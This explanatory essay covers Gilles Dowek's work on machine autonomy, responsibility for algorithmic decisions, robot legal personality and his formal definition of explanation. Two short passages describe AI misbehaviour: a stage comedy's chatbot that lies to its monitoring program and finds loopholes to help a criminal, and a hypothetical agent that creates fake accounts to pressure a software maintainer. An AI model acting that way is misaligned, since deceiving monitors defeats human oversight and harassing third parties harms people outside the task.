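# Gilles Dowek on machine autonomy and responsibility for algorithmic decisions

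## Dowek's work, and what "autonomous" meant in the 2014 robotics report

Gilles Dowek (1966–2025) was a French logician and computer scientist. He worked at Inria, the French national research institute for computer science, and taught at the École polytechnique and later at the École normale supérieure Paris-Saclay. He mainly studied how computers can process mathematical proofs. According to Université Paris-Saclay's *Gilles Dowek* (2024), his doctoral thesis dealt with algorithms that check whether a proof is correct and, in some cases, construct one. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, whether a person or a computer carries it out. Dowek later founded Deducteam, a research team that aimed to create a common framework for the many incompatible proof systems in existence.

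He also worked on the safety of aerospace systems. According to his web page, *Gilles Dowek*, he was a consultant for the National Institute of Aerospace, which is linked to NASA's Langley research center. There he helped develop ACCoRD and its accompanying mathematical proof. ACCoRD is a system that detects when aircraft are on course to come too close to each other and coordinates how they avoid it.

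For general readers, Dowek wrote books on logic, computation and language, and a monthly column in the magazine *Pour la Science* from 2014 to 2021. *Le Temps des algorithmes*, which he wrote with the computer scientist Serge Abiteboul, came out in 2017. He sat on two ethics committees, CERNA and CNPEN. Allistene, the alliance of French public research bodies in computing, set up CERNA as its ethics commission in late 2012. CNPEN, the national pilot committee for digital ethics, first met in December 2019 at the government's request. Dowek died on 21 July 2025. *Le temps d'un au revoir* (2025), an obituary by the Société informatique de France, the French computing society, ends with his remark to an audience in 2023 that nobody can understand the world by asking first whether a thing is good or bad, and that the first questions have to be what it is, how it works and where it comes from.

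### Two senses of autonomy, and two of responsibility

People call machines "autonomous" in two senses. Operational autonomy is a machine's capacity to work without a human operator in a complex, changing environment. A machine can have it without having free will. Moral autonomy is the capacity to set one's own ends or rules and to answer for them. A robot vacuum cleaner that steers round a chair that has been moved has some operational autonomy, but it cannot decide that quiet matters more than a clean floor while the baby next door is asleep, and nobody would ask it to justify the noise. Its owner can make that decision and may have to justify it to the neighbours.

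People easily move from the operational sense of "autonomous" to the moral one. Dowek (2019), in *Instinct, language, and artificial intelligence*, argued that an old story, in which human beings make a human-like creature and things go wrong, was "contaminating" thought about the ethics of computing. His examples range from Galatea and the Golem to HAL 9000, and he thought robots and computers had not changed the story's core. Germain, Kirchner and Tessier (2022), in *Pour une éthique du numérique*, the CNPEN's collective book, wrote that the words "autonomous" and "intelligent", when applied to digital systems, can themselves lead to confusion with living things.

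French also uses one word, *responsabilité*, for both moral responsibility and legal liability, which English can keep apart. Moral responsibility means being open to blame or praise for an act or its effects. Legal liability is a legal duty to repair a harm or undergo punishment for it. When a child kicks a ball through a neighbour's window, the parents may have to pay for the glass although they did nothing wrong, while a passer-by who saw it coming and kept quiet may deserve some blame but owe nothing. Similarly, if a robot has no moral autonomy, there is no point in blaming it, but somebody still has to pay for the damage it causes.

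### Who wrote the 2014 report

Dowek's first committee, CERNA, gave its fullest treatment of machine autonomy in *Éthique de la recherche en robotique* (2014). Allistene had asked CERNA to consider the limits of robots' autonomy and decision-making power, and researchers' responsibility for the actions of robots they design.

Six people drafted the report: Raja Chatila, who led the group, Max Dauchet, Laurence Devillers, Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, Alexei Grinbaum and Catherine Tessier. Dowek was not one of them, but he was one of the nineteen members of the full commission, which examined the draft, amended it and adopted it unanimously as its own opinion. The report therefore provides context for his views, but no passage in it is attributed to him. His own papers on the ethics of computing appeared from 2019 on, judging by the titles and dates in his list *Philosophy of sciences papers*.

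### From the metro to the robot

CERNA defined a robot's autonomy as its capacity to function independently of a human operator or of another machine, with non-trivial behaviour in complex and variable environments. This is operational autonomy, and the last part of the definition excludes many machines that run without an operator. The commission used the term "automatism" for the operation of a driverless metro, which only speeds up and brakes along its rails, has no representation of its surroundings, and detects its position only by passing photoelectric cells.

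The 2014 report described a continuum from the fully predictable metro to a robot moving about in a complex environment, with predictability falling along the way. A robot's sensors are imprecise, and it may misinterpret their data or fail to move as planned, so some of its decisions and actions can surprise even the people who built it. A robot that also learns from experience may surprise them more.

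The glossary entry "Autonomie et automatisme" also distinguishes *autonomie opérationnelle*, the capacity to act, from *autonomie décisionnelle*, the capacity to make decisions. Elsewhere in the report, the capacity to make decisions means reasoning about perception and action in order to make non-trivial choices. "Autonomy of action" is a safer translation of *autonomie opérationnelle* than "operational autonomy", which in its broad sense covers both capacities. CERNA applied both terms to eight kinds of machine as they existed in 2014.

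| Machine | Autonomy of action | Autonomy of decision |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical robot | None, apart from damping tremors and abrupt movements | None |
| Automatic metro | Very limited | None; its logic is fully determined |
| Aircraft autopilot | Yes | None; it cannot change the route or destination |
| Military drone | Yes, between programmed waypoints | None |
| Mars rover | Yes, over short distances | The beginnings of it |
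| Experimental or military rough-terrain robot | Yes | Limited at most |
| Driverless car | Yes | Yes |
| Commercial humanoid robot | Yes, in standing and walking | Very limited |

The surgical robot is mechanically sophisticated but has almost no autonomy, because the surgeon moves it with hand controls. The autopilot ranks above the metro because wind is harder to deal with than rails. CERNA concluded in 2014 that the autonomy robots had was mostly autonomy of action, and that decisional autonomy was a research goal that existed mainly in experimental systems.

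Even at the highest level in the table, decisional autonomy is far from moral autonomy. A driverless car chooses only how to reach a destination, including when to swerve, when to stop and perhaps which road to take. The commission came closest to the moral sense in its definition of a robot, which allows that a machine may sometimes determine its own objectives, possibly in reaction to events. Its best example is a household robot that can perform first aid and can estimate, up to a point, whether to start doing so unasked. But somebody decided beforehand that the robot should rescue people, and the robot only judges whether it is time to do so.

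CERNA also considered programs meant to make a robot follow moral rules, such as those of humanitarian law in armed conflict. It saw difficulties both in turning general principles into instructions for a particular situation and in getting the robot to interpret its data well enough to apply them, which on a battlefield means telling a combatant from a non-combatant. The commission concluded that nobody can equip an autonomous robot with perfectly adequate ethical rules. Even a robot that followed such rules would be following its programmers' rules, so it would still lack moral autonomy.

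CERNA counted only physical machines as robots, so the report leaves out conversational programs, automated stock-market bidders and other software. CERNA thought the ethical problems of such software were different in nature and common to all digital technology. This omission matters for Dowek's later work, because the report does not cover programs like the one in the abstract of Dowek (2023), in *Explanation*, which turns down a bank loan.

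### The human and the robot as one system

CERNA told researchers to design autonomy for a system made up of the robot and a human being, not for the robot in isolation. What that requires depends on who the person is.

An operator is a professional in the field where the robot works, trained to control it but with no expertise in robotics. A user benefits from the robot's functions without knowing how they work. Someone who buys a robot vacuum cleaner for the living room is a user, while a cleaning worker who runs a cleaning robot and a surgeon who guides a surgical robot are operators. CERNA reasoned that the owner of a driverless car will be an operator if the driving licence of the future includes training in switching the autonomous functions on and off, and a user otherwise. The report's recommendations are for the designer, who builds the system. The distinction affects responsibility,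 since it is hard to blame people for failing to correct a machine that nobody taught them to understand.

When a robot has an operator, its autonomy also depends on how many decisions the operator delegates, or hands to a computer instead of making personally. The operator may make every decision or delegate them all, usually keeping the power to step in. Between these extremes, a drone may fly itself while a person interprets its pictures. The commission called this the sharing of authority, meaning that either the human or the robot holds the power to decide for each function at each moment. Whether a drone is autonomous therefore differs from one function to the next.

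The seven recommendations on autonomy are numbered AUT-1 to AUT-7. AUT-1 deals with taking back control. Researchers must consider when the operator or user can or must take over from the machine, when the machine may take over from a human impaired by workload, stress or emotion, and whether people can disengage the autonomous functions. This last question is harder for a robot in a private home, because the person who wants to switch it off may be failing physically or in judgement. CERNA did not say whether the robot should be able to refuse, or on what objective basis. It required researchers to raise the question but left the answer to each project, so a team could comply with AUT-1 and still build a robot that nobody can turn off. This approach fits CERNA's stated aim of encouraging vigilance without setting norms that would soon be out of date.

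AUT-3 concerns the robot's effects on its operator. Trust bias is the operator's tendency to defer to the robot's decisions. Moral distancing, which the report also calls by the English term "moral buffer", can arise when a screen or other interface separates the operator from a robot that can wound or kill, such as an armed drone or a surgical robot. Operators may then think less about the consequences and feel less responsible. The main cause is distance, whether real or created by the interface. CERNA also noted that a drone operator far from the fighting is in no danger and should be able to stay calmer.

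CERNA wrote that the operator's *feeling* of responsibility shrinks. It never suggested that the responsibility itself shrinks or passes to the robot. In AUT-2, it added a related duty for designers, who must ensure that the robot does not take decisions without the operator's knowledge, so that the operator is not mistaken about the robot's state. An operator who was not informed of the robot's decisions has a better excuse than one who stopped paying attention.

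### Traces, and who answers afterwards

In AUT-7, CERNA asks researchers to build tracing tools into a robot from the design stage, so that it is possible to explain what the robot decided and did. If it went round an obstacle on the left, someone should be able to go back through the calculation and find out why. The explanations may be limited, but they should come at several levels, for robotics experts, operators and users. Engineers need them to find the cause of a malfunction and improve the robot, and after a harm they help establish how responsibility divides among the people involved. For both reasons, the commission wanted an excellent record of the moment when the robot in the first-aid case switched into rescue mode.

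CERNA concluded that complete tracing is out of reach. Results in computability theory, the study of what algorithms can and cannot do, imply that a program's output cannot always be explained. Input data may also be imprecise, and the effects of numerical constants in the code can be hard to spell out. The method for determining responsibility therefore depends on records that will sometimes be inadequate, and the report offers no alternative for those cases. Dowek treated this kind of gap as a research problem. In a May 2017 talk, included in the Académie des sciences' *Les enjeux scientifiques de l'éthique du numérique* (2017), he listed the justification of a judgement or decision among the problems that ethical questions had raised and that computer scientists could not yet solve. His 2023 paper is an attempt to define explanation formally.

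According to CERNA, researchers cannot be held solely responsible for the potential impact of their work, but they share in a collective responsibility. The uses of an invention are partly unpredictable, which the commission saw as a reason for more ethical reflection rather than an excuse. In keeping with this view, "the researcher" in its recommendations also refers to research communities and institutions. CERNA thought some choices should not be left to researchers at all. For example, a driverless car may one day have to either hit a pedestrian or endanger its passenger. In the commission's view, scientists should inform the debate about such choices, but society as a whole should decide.

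Allistene had asked a narrower question, about the researcher's responsibility for the actions of a particular robot. Shared responsibility for the impact of research does not determine who is to blame, or who pays, when a robot injures someone. Allistene had also asked for recommendations on the law. CERNA declined to make any, calling them premature while uses of robots were only just emerging, and proposed working groups of lawyers and roboticists instead. It noted that some people wanted to give robots rights or legal personality, but took no side.

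## Who answers for what an algorithm does: the 2017 book and later statements

CERNA's 2014 report left out software without a body. Dowek took up that subject with Serge Abiteboul in *Le Temps des algorithmes*, a short book for general readers published in January 2017. Cambridge University Press published the English translation, *The Age of Algorithms*, in 2020. In its twelfth chapter, *The Responsibility of Algorithms*, Abiteboul and Dowek (2020) asked whether an algorithm can do harm. Their answer, which they considered fairly predictable, was that people can use an algorithm, like any tool, for better or for worse.

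### The altered payslip

Abiteboul and Dowek gave the example of a payroll program. An algorithm works out most people's pay each month, and anyone able to change it could easily make it give some employees a bonus because of their gender, nationality, political opinions or skin colour. They called such discrimination morally reprehensible whether a human or an algorithm carries it out.

Having a computer add the bonuses instead of a clerk does not excuse them, since an accountant who entered the same bonuses in a ledger by hand would wrong the same colleagues. But this does not mean the program is to blame, because it would add any bonus that somebody had coded. The blame has to go to people, and Abiteboul and Dowek do not specify in the chapter's opening who alters the program.

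Suppose a programmer in the company's own computing department does it on a manager's orders. The programmer is the designer, and both the programmer and the manager are to blame, because both know what the new line of code does and either could have refused. The operator is the payroll clerk who runs the program at the end of each month. If nobody told the clerk about the change, the clerk is not to blame unless the total for bonuses jumps and the clerk notices but keeps quiet. The employees are the users. Some of them receive money for a bad reason, but they did nothing to cause this. Legal liability may fall on someone else. If the programmer acted alone, out of prejudice, the employer may still have to make up the missing pay.

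The victims may never find out, because an employee who gets no bonus still sees the agreed salary, correctly added up, and has no reason to complain. The discrimination shows only when someone compares payslips. Researchers have used similar comparisons to test programs whose code they could not read. Abiteboul (2021), in *Qualité, équité, transparence, vérification et explicabilité des décisions algorithmiques*, described a tool called AdFisher that created profiles of internet users identical except for gender. It revealed that Google's advertising system showed men advertisements for better-paid jobs much more often than it showed them to women. An auditor could test the payroll program in the same way, with pairs of invented employees who differ only in nationality.

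### How far an algorithm is like a tool

The payslip example is an imperfect fit for the comparison with a tool. Someone who hits a neighbour with a hammer has not changed the hammer, and nobody blames the manufacturer. But whoever adds the discriminatory bonus changes the program, and a clerk who then uses it exactly as instructed does harm. The designer's choices therefore count for much more with an algorithm than with a hammer, where the main question is what the user did.

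The publisher came close to this point in its presentation of the French edition, reprinted by Canal Académie (2017), though a blurb is weak evidence of the authors' detailed views. The publisher wrote that algorithms are creations of the human mind and are what we wanted them to be, but that the solutions they provide are not neutral. It listed responsibility, along with work, property and privacy, among the notions that algorithms are radically transforming, and said it is up to us to decide which way the balance tips.

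The claim that algorithms are what we wanted them to be is also hard to defend, and Abiteboul, writing without Dowek in 2021, gave a good counterexample. The website of the office-supplies chain Staples charged more for staplers in poor neighbourhoods, and the company did not know it. Its software linked the price to the customer's distance from a shop that sold staplers, and such shops are rare in poor neighbourhoods. Nobody had written code about poor people, so there is no culprit like the one in the payslip case. One can still ask whether the company should have compared prices by district before using the software, and what it did once it knew. The accusation is then one of carelessness, mainly against the company, which chose the rule and used it.

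Checking does not always settle the matter either. Abiteboul's other case is COMPAS, a program that helps American judges decide on conditional release. Analysts found that it disadvantaged ethnic minorities by reproducing some judges' biases. They also found it fair under one formal definition of fairness and unfair under another. Both definitions seem convincing, but the program could not satisfy both at once, so somebody has to choose between them. That person can at least explain and defend the choice.

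Algorithms also differ from human decision-makers in scale. Chatila (2022), in *Calcul algorithmique, responsabilité humaine*, pointed out that human decisions vary because one person who knows about a social bias may try to compensate for it, while another may do the opposite. An AI system decides in the same direction every time. A biased payroll program can harm employees at every company that buys it, while a prejudiced clerk's decisions affect only one office.

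Large programs also have many makers. In a post for Cambridge University Press's blog, Abiteboul and Dowek compared algorithms to cathedrals and noted that thousands of people contribute to a search engine or a telephone's operating system. They still called the result a tool, one that at last matched humanity's aspirations. But when so many people each write a small part of a program, it may be impossible to find one whose contribution deserves much blame. This is a reason to hold the organisation that assembled and released the program responsible, though it doesn't support holding the program itself responsible.

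### Dowek's talks from 2017 to 2022, and a play

Four months after the book came out, on 23 May 2017, Dowek spoke on ethics and algorithms at the Académie des sciences. He argued that ethical questions do more than constrain researchers. They also produce new scientific problems, as questions about computer security had done earlier. Concern for privacy had led to much research on making data anonymous, and the plan for electronic voting had led researchers to design voting protocols and study their limits. His examples of problems still unsolved in 2017 were the justification of decisions and the fairness of algorithms such as *admission post-bac*, which assigned French school-leavers to places in higher education.

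For a long time, people had assigned the places through a completely opaque process. In his 2021 article, Abiteboul thought that *admission post-bac* and its successor, Parcoursup, had made the process fairer, and that once the code was open, anyone could study the rules and contest them. He did not think openness was enough. An error in the public code of the encryption software in Debian, a free operating system, weakened its security for two years before anybody read the code closely enough to find it.

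The 2017 talk is consistent with the book but complicates the designer's position. If nobody yet knows how to make an admissions algorithm fair, or what would count as justifying its decisions, it seems harsh to blame a programmer for failing to do so. One can still blame an institution for using the algorithm anyway. Dowek's abstract does not discuss this. Laurence Devillers, a computer scientist who spoke at the same session, asked directly in her abstract who is responsible when a machine that learns malfunctions.

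In *Machine learning et éthique*, a talk given on 25 September 2020, Dowek (2020) said that computing raises ethical questions very different from those that medicine and the life sciences have raised since Hippocrates. One was whether a non-human being, such as an algorithm or a robot, can have values. The comparison with a tool does not cover this question, since nobody asks whether a hammer has values. Another was what makes human beings singular, which he said we had believed settled. The abstract does not answer either question, so it is not evidence that he had changed his mind since the book.

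In the abstract of *Ethical challenges for artificial intelligence*, a talk of 14 April, Dowek (2022) returns to the same questions and makes his most direct remark on accountability. He writes that making a program's decisions intelligible to the people involved is key "if they are to be taken accountable". "They" may refer to the people, meaning that nobody can fairly answer for a decision they could not understand. It may also refer to the decisions, which would then need to be intelligible before anyone could call them to account. It cannot refer to the program itself, because "they" is plural.

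Dowek also wrote a chapter, "Un objet informatique a-t-il une éthique ?" ("Does a computing object have an ethics?"), for the CNPEN's 2022 collective book. In its obituary of Dowek, the Société informatique de France cited the chapter for an ethical demand the society had inherited from him, that computing should serve human beings and not enslave them. Liability was probably never at the centre of his interests. In its 2024 portrait of him, the university singles out personal data and proper names, and mentions his proposals for handling name changes in databases.

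Dowek's longest treatment of a chatbot is a comedy, *Qui a hacké Garoutzia ?* (Abiteboul, Devillers and Dowek, 2023), first staged in Avignon that July. It follows a conversational assistant through three owners. The manufacturer, BotPower, wipes its memory between owners, but the chatbot still remembers some of what should have been erased. It also lies to the program that monitors it and finds exceptions to the laws of robotics that let it help a petty criminal. When its third owner presses it about those crimes, it replies that it is only applying BotPower's rules.

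The owner then asks who gave the chatbot this freedom, and he and a police commissioner look for a person who altered its code. As in the payslip case, they assume that somebody must have changed the program because it behaves strangely. The play is a farce by three authors, so a line in it is not a statement of Dowek's position. The play also includes behaviour that nobody coded. The chatbot picks up the commissioner's slang within minutes of meeting her, because its algorithm learns from the people it talks to.

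### Should a robot be liable in law?

Learning of this kind is the main reason some lawyers want to make robots legal persons. Rozenfeld (2021), in *IA : pour un droit de rupture*, interviewed Alain Bensoussan, a French lawyer who had argued for this since at least 2015. Bensoussan distinguished a machine, which does the same thing under the same conditions, from a robot, which makes decisions, moves about and learns. Two driverless cars from the same manufacturer will behave differently if one learned in London and the other in Mexico City. Bensoussan therefore thinks a law that makes the manufacturer liable for both is arbitrary and will not last.

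A French ordinance of April 2021 had just done roughly that, moving liability from the driver to the manufacturer while the car drives itself. Bensoussan accepted it as an interim way of compensating victims, comparable to making parents liable for their children. He also read it as a tacit admission that the car is autonomous, since the driver can delegate driving to it, and concluded that the car should be responsible. He proposed giving robots legal personality like that of a company. The robot's insurance would compensate the victim without anyone having to prove fault, much as motor insurance already does for pedestrians.

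The argument from delegation is weak. People let a thermostat decide when to turn on the boiler, and nobody concludes that the thermostat is responsible for the result. The argument confuses operational autonomy with moral autonomy, as the word "autonomous" encourages people to do. The London and Mexico City example is better, but the manufacturer decided to sell a car that goes on learning after it leaves the factory, and can reasonably answer for that decision. Bensoussan's comparison with motor insurance counts against him, because motor insurance compensates pedestrians without making the car a person. A robot has no money, so an owner or a manufacturer would still have to pay its premiums.

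Raja Chatila, who led the drafting of the 2014 report, took the opposite view. In his 2022 article, he argued that people are responsible for their acts because they can choose their own objectives and how to achieve them, and that an artificial agent can do neither. In his view, only the designer and the user know what the data stand for, and the system cannot deliberate about dignity or responsibility because it understands neither concept. He called the concept of an artificial moral agent nonsense and considered "autonomous vehicle" a misnomer for a car with automated driving. The CNPEN's April 2021 opinion, *Le « véhicule autonome »*, puts the phrase in quotation marks in its title and covers legal liability after accidents in an annex. This wording is the committee's, so it cannot be attributed to Dowek.

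Chatila's argument is convincing about moral responsibility, but it does not refute Bensoussan, who was mostly talking about who pays. A company cannot feel remorse, yet the law treats it as a person because that is convenient. The question is whether treating robots as persons would also be convenient, and the practical objection to that seems stronger than the philosophical one. In *Procès de l'intelligence artificielle à la Cour d'appel de Paris*, a transcript from the French free-software association April, Benjamin Bayart objected that giving the program in a car legal personality would make the program the guilty party and mask the responsibility of its publisher.

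A person interviewed by Grégory Aimar likewise called such a status a screen between the injured person and the company that designed the robot. Aimar then raised the case of a Belgian man who killed himself in March 2023 after a chatbot encouraged him. The interviewee held the designer responsible, but only to a limited extent, because the man's illness also played a part. It is difficult to see what anyone would gain here by making the chatbot a defendant.

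Liability can be divided without creating a new legal person. Planète Robots' *Les conséquences de l'IA sur la responsabilité* (2015) proposed a "cascade", in which the parties share liability in a fixed order. Dowek did not take a side on legal personality in the opening of the 2017 chapter or in the abstracts of his talks. His remark that algorithms are like any tool fits better with Chatila's position, but a person can hold that view of moral blame and still accept a legal fiction for insurance purposes.

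### Harm that nobody specified

In the payslip case, an investigator can eventually find the line of code and the person who wrote it. AI agents, which choose their own steps in a long task, can do harm without any such line. Suppose a company tells an agent to get a change accepted into a software project that a volunteer maintains. When the volunteer refuses, the agent creates a dozen fake accounts to complain until the volunteer gives in, though nobody asked for fake accounts and no line of code mentions them.

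The comparison with a tool is weakest in cases like this. In *Intelligence artificielle*, an article for the newspaper *Les Echos*, Pavie (2026) concluded that modern AI systems can act in ways that make it impossible to assign clear human responsibility. Turner was more cautious in *Responsibility for AI*. He reviewed existing legal mechanisms, including negligence, product liability, vicarious liability and no-fault compensation, and found difficulties in applying each to systems that can act unforeseeably.

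Pavie's conclusion goes too far. Even when nobody ordered or could have predicted the particular step an agent took, and so perhaps nobody deserves blame for it, people can answer for the choices they made earlier. The designer trained the model and decided how thoroughly to test it. The operator decided which accounts and networks it could reach, and whether anyone would watch it. The user set the task, perhaps carelessly. What people can foresee also changes. Once an agent is known to have created fake accounts, the next company that gives a similar agent free access to the internet can hardly say it had no idea this could happen. No-fault compensation does not require that anyone could have foreseen the harm.

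European Union law imposes no-fault liability for defective products. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 expressly counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026; the 1985 directive still governs earlier ones. Under the new directive, the manufacturer is liable for damage that a defect causes, and so is the maker of a defective component. If the manufacturer is outside the Union, the injured person can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. Courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning after its release, which partly answers Bensoussan's objection about cars that learn in different cities. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover discrimination alone, so the employees in Abiteboul and Dowek's example would have to rely on other laws.

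## The 2023 paper: a delegated decision must come with an explanation

Dowek said in 2017 that computer scientists did not yet know how to justify a program's decisions. His 2023 paper *Explanation: from ethics to logic*, published in the *Annals of the Japan Association for Philosophy of Science*, is a first attempt to solve part of that problem. Because he wrote it alone, it is better evidence of his own views than the committee reports or the books he co-wrote.

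### The clerk and the customer

Dowek holds that a bank clerk who refuses a customer's loan application ought to explain the decision, and he names four values that an explanation serves. One is transparency, because the customer wants to know the rules under which the bank turned her down. Another is equality, because she wants to be sure that the same rules apply to everyone. An explanation also gives her agency, since she can use it to improve her application, and it respects her dignity by treating her as a rational being on the same level as the clerk.

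Some of these values can be present without the others. If the bank lends only to people over twenty-five, a younger customer can learn the rule and check that it applies to everyone, but she can only wait until she is old enough to qualify.

If the clerk delegates the decision to a computer, the customer has the same reasons for wanting an explanation, so Dowek concludes that the computer's decision must come with one. Two people can manage with an informal understanding of what an explanation is, because a dissatisfied customer can say so and the clerk can try again. But a programmer has to know in advance what the program should produce, so Dowek thinks we need a formal definition.

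### Why a proof is not enough

Dowek first tries to define an explanation as a proof, because logicians already have a precise concept of proof. His example is the theorem that the perpendicular bisectors of the sides of a triangle ABC meet at one point. The perpendicular bisector of a side consists of the points equally far from its two ends. The point where the bisectors of AB and BC meet is therefore as far from A as from B, and as far from B as from C. This makes it as far from A as from C, so it is on the third bisector too. This proof shows that the three lines meet and explains why.

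Other proofs establish that something is true without explaining why. Dowek gives four examples, the best known being the proof of the four colour theorem, which states that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries always differ. In 1976 Appel, Haken and Koch reduced the infinitely many possible maps to 1,482 and checked one by one that each has a certain property. Dowek thought these checks needed an explanation more than they provided one. Someone who drew 1,482 triangles and found that the bisectors met in every one would want to know why.

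A weather forecast of 19°C for Tokyo is also a kind of proof, but it is about a simplified world defined by the forecasters' equations. Observation shows how closely that world resembles the real one. Each step of the computation seems to explain a little, but there are too many steps for anyone to put the explanations together. This is a problem for the traces that CERNA wanted robots to keep, because a complete record of a long computation may explain very little.

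The amount of data is the obstacle to explaining the decisions of a program that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. The program compares a new picture with its stored examples and finds that the picture is closer, on average, to the dogs. That is a reason to think the picture shows a dog, but it does not explain why the way a remark about the ears or the muzzle would.

The last example is 7678 × 3706 = 28454668. Long multiplication proves it, but since Dowek chose the two numbers at random, there seems to be nothing to explain.

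### Why 12345679 × 36 gives only fours

He then turns to a multiplication that does seem to need explaining:

12345679 × 36 = 444444444

The first number contains the digits in order, except for the 8, and the result is nine 4s. Long multiplication also proves this, but a reader who has done it still does not know why every digit is a 4.

The explanation starts from the fact that 36 is 9 × 4. Since 12345679 × 9 = 111111111, a row of nine 1s, multiplying both sides by 4 gives a row of nine 4s. Nothing here depends on the choice of 4. Multiplying by 7 instead gives 12345679 × 63 = 777777777, and for any digit n from 1 to 9,

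12345679 × 9 × n = 111111111 × n

Lewis Carroll used this as a party trick. He asked a child to name her favourite digit, multiplied it by 9 in his head, and had her multiply 12345679 by the result.

Dowek calls this explanation partial, because we still do not know why 12345679 × 9 is a row of 1s. To find out, he divides 111111111 by 9 by hand. The first step leaves a remainder of 1. Bringing down the next 1 makes 11, which is 9 × 1 + 2, so the next digit of the answer is 1 and the remainder is 2. The next number is 21, which is 9 × 2 + 3. In general, after a remainder of n, the next number to divide is 10n + 1, which equals 9n + (n + 1), so the next digit is n and the next remainder is n + 1. This works until the remainder is 8. The next number is then 81, which is exactly 9 × 9, so the last digit is 9 and the answer has no 8.

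The argument also works for longer rows and other number systems. Dividing twenty-seven 1s by 9 gives 12345679012345679012345679, and in base 20 a similar number produces rows of nineteen identical digits. Dowek concludes that the more general the intermediate statement, the more the proof explains.

### The cut

His first definition follows from this. An explanation of a statement is a proof that establishes a general statement generically and then applies it to the particular case. "Generically" means that the argument works for an arbitrary n, without checking each value separately. Nine separate multiplications would confirm the rule about 12345679 but wouldn't show why it holds.

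Logicians call a proof of this form a cut on the universal quantifier (∀, "for every"). In the table, A[n] stands for the equation above, and π[n] for the argument that proves it.

| Step | In symbols | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prove the statement for an arbitrary n | π[n] proves A[n] | Multiply both sides of 12345679 × 9 = 111111111 by n |
| Introduce the quantifier | ∀n A[n] | The equation holds for every digit from 1 to 9 |
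| Eliminate the quantifier | A[4] | 12345679 × 36 = 444444444 |

One can leave out the detour and write 4 in place of n from the start. The result, π[4], is still a proof, but it no longer shows that 4 was only one case among nine. Minao Kukita, a philosopher who spoke at a symposium where Dowek also lectured, makes a related point in *What are explanations worth in science?* about proofs that introduce a general statement and then eliminate it. Logicians call such proofs non-normal, Kukita says, but mathematics as a collective activity cannot do without them. People can pass a simple, general result on to others, who can apply it to new cases.

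A general explanation matters to the bank's customer for a similar reason. She can check that the bank treated her like everyone else only if the clerk gives her a rule that applies to them too.

The same statement can have one proof that explains it and another that does not. For example, no whole number has 1,800 as its square. The square of 42 is 1,764 and the square of 43 is 1,849. Since larger numbers have larger squares, the squares of numbers up to 42 are too small and those of numbers from 43 on are too large. The numbers up to 42 could also be ruled out by squaring each number from 0 to 42, but Dowek considers that version non-explanatory. He accepts that there is no exact boundary between the two kinds of proof. A proof with two cases can still explain something, one with twelve explains less, and one with 1,482 hardly explains anything. He compares this to the distinction between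 microscopic and macroscopic objects, which has no exact boundary either, although a quark falls on one side and a whale on the other.

### Small and fast

In modern logic, following the mathematicians Brouwer, Heyting and Kolmogorov, a proof that something holds for every x is an algorithm that turns any x into a proof for that x. A cut therefore contains an algorithm and an input, and Dowek widens his definition of an explanation to any such pair that yields a proof of the statement. In his example, the postman delivered a book today, and the explanation is that someone ordered it from a bookshop yesterday. The bookshop acts as an algorithm that turns orders into deliveries, and yesterday's order is the input. The book itself is a proof that a book has arrived, but it doesn't explain why it arrived.

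Under this wider definition, the weather forecast again counts as explained, because a forecasting program and its sensor readings are also an algorithm and an input. Dowek answers that nobody can follow the forecast step by step, since the program is large and takes a long time to run. In his final definition, an explanation is therefore a small and fast algorithm together with an input, such that applying the algorithm to the input produces a proof of the statement. He compares the bank's duty to give its customer an explanation she can understand with a court's duty to provide an interpreter for someone who does not speak the country's language.

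Since "small" and "fast" are matters of degree, so is explanation. Dowek suggests, as an example, a threshold based on Kolmogorov complexity, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A program and its input would count as an explanation if together they were shorter than the statement they explain. This works badly for a single loan, because "the bank refused the application" is already shorter than almost any rule and set of facts that would explain it. It would work better for the bank's whole archive, since a one-line rule that reproduces ten thousand past decisions is much shorter than the list. Dowek presents the definition itself as a first attempt.

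### Two refused loans

The simplest case is a bank that rejects every application without a guarantor, a person who promises to repay the loan if the borrower cannot. The rule is the general statement, and the input is the fact that a particular customer has no guarantor. She can work out the result in her head. The bank doesn't have to prove the rule, which Dowek treats as an axiom. She can ask whether her neighbour also needed a guarantor, and look for one herself.

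Explaining a refusal is harder when the bank uses a model trained on thousands of past borrowers. In *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) describe a model that estimates each applicant's risk of default. The bank refuses anyone whose risk is above a set limit. The applicant in their example has a monthly income of 900 euros, a stable job and two recent defaults. A common technique called SHAP divides her score into contributions. The score starts from a baseline of 0.4, her income adds 0.2, her defaults add 0.3 and her job subtracts 0.1, so the total is 0.8 and the bank refuses her.

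This breakdown is useful, but it does not meet Dowek's definition, because the numbers apply to one applicant and two defaults may not add 0.3 for anyone else. Tajouri and colleagues also give an explanation in the form of a rule, under which the bank refuses applicants with an income below 1,000 and more than one recent default. That is the right form, provided the rule holds for every applicant. If the bank can confirm the rule only by testing invented applicants one by one, it is in the same position as the mathematicians who checked 1,482 maps.

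The bank could also tell her that it refuses everyone with a score above 0.6 and that hers was 0.8. This rule is general, short and quick to apply, so it meets the definition, but the customer learns almost nothing from it. Like one explanation of 12345679 × 9, it rests on a fact that itself needs explaining. Dowek recognised that explanations can be partial in this way, but he gave no rule for how far back a bank's explanation must go.

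Dowek thought that one way to explain predictions made from data was to look for general statements. For example, one technique picks out the small square of a photograph that shows a crescent moon. Dowek reads this as the general statement that any picture containing that square most likely shows a crescent moon, whatever else is in it. But a statement that explains well may predict badly. It often rains in Strasbourg the day after it rains in Paris, because the prevailing wind is from the west. That rule would explain the rain in Strasbourg if it were reliable, but the numerical forecast is more accurate.

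A bank may face the same choice between a simple rule and a model that predicts defaults better. If every delegated decision must strictly come with an explanation, the bank can't use the better model when nobody can explain its results. Dowek did not draw that conclusion. It seems to me only partly right for loans, because a somewhat less accurate rule costs the bank money, while in medicine it could lead to deaths.

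### An unjust rule also explains

Dowek concedes that a bank could decide according to an applicant's gender, sexual orientation or eye colour and still be completely transparent, because it could explain each refusal by citing the rule. An explanation is therefore not enough to make a decision good, but Dowek considers it a precondition for bringing in other values, such as gender equality, because people can object to a rule once they know it.

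"Precondition" is a little too strong. Researchers used AdFisher to reveal the bias in Google's job advertisements without any explanation from the company, but they could create as many profiles as they liked. The claim is much more convincing in the case of a customer with one refused application, who has nothing to compare it with.

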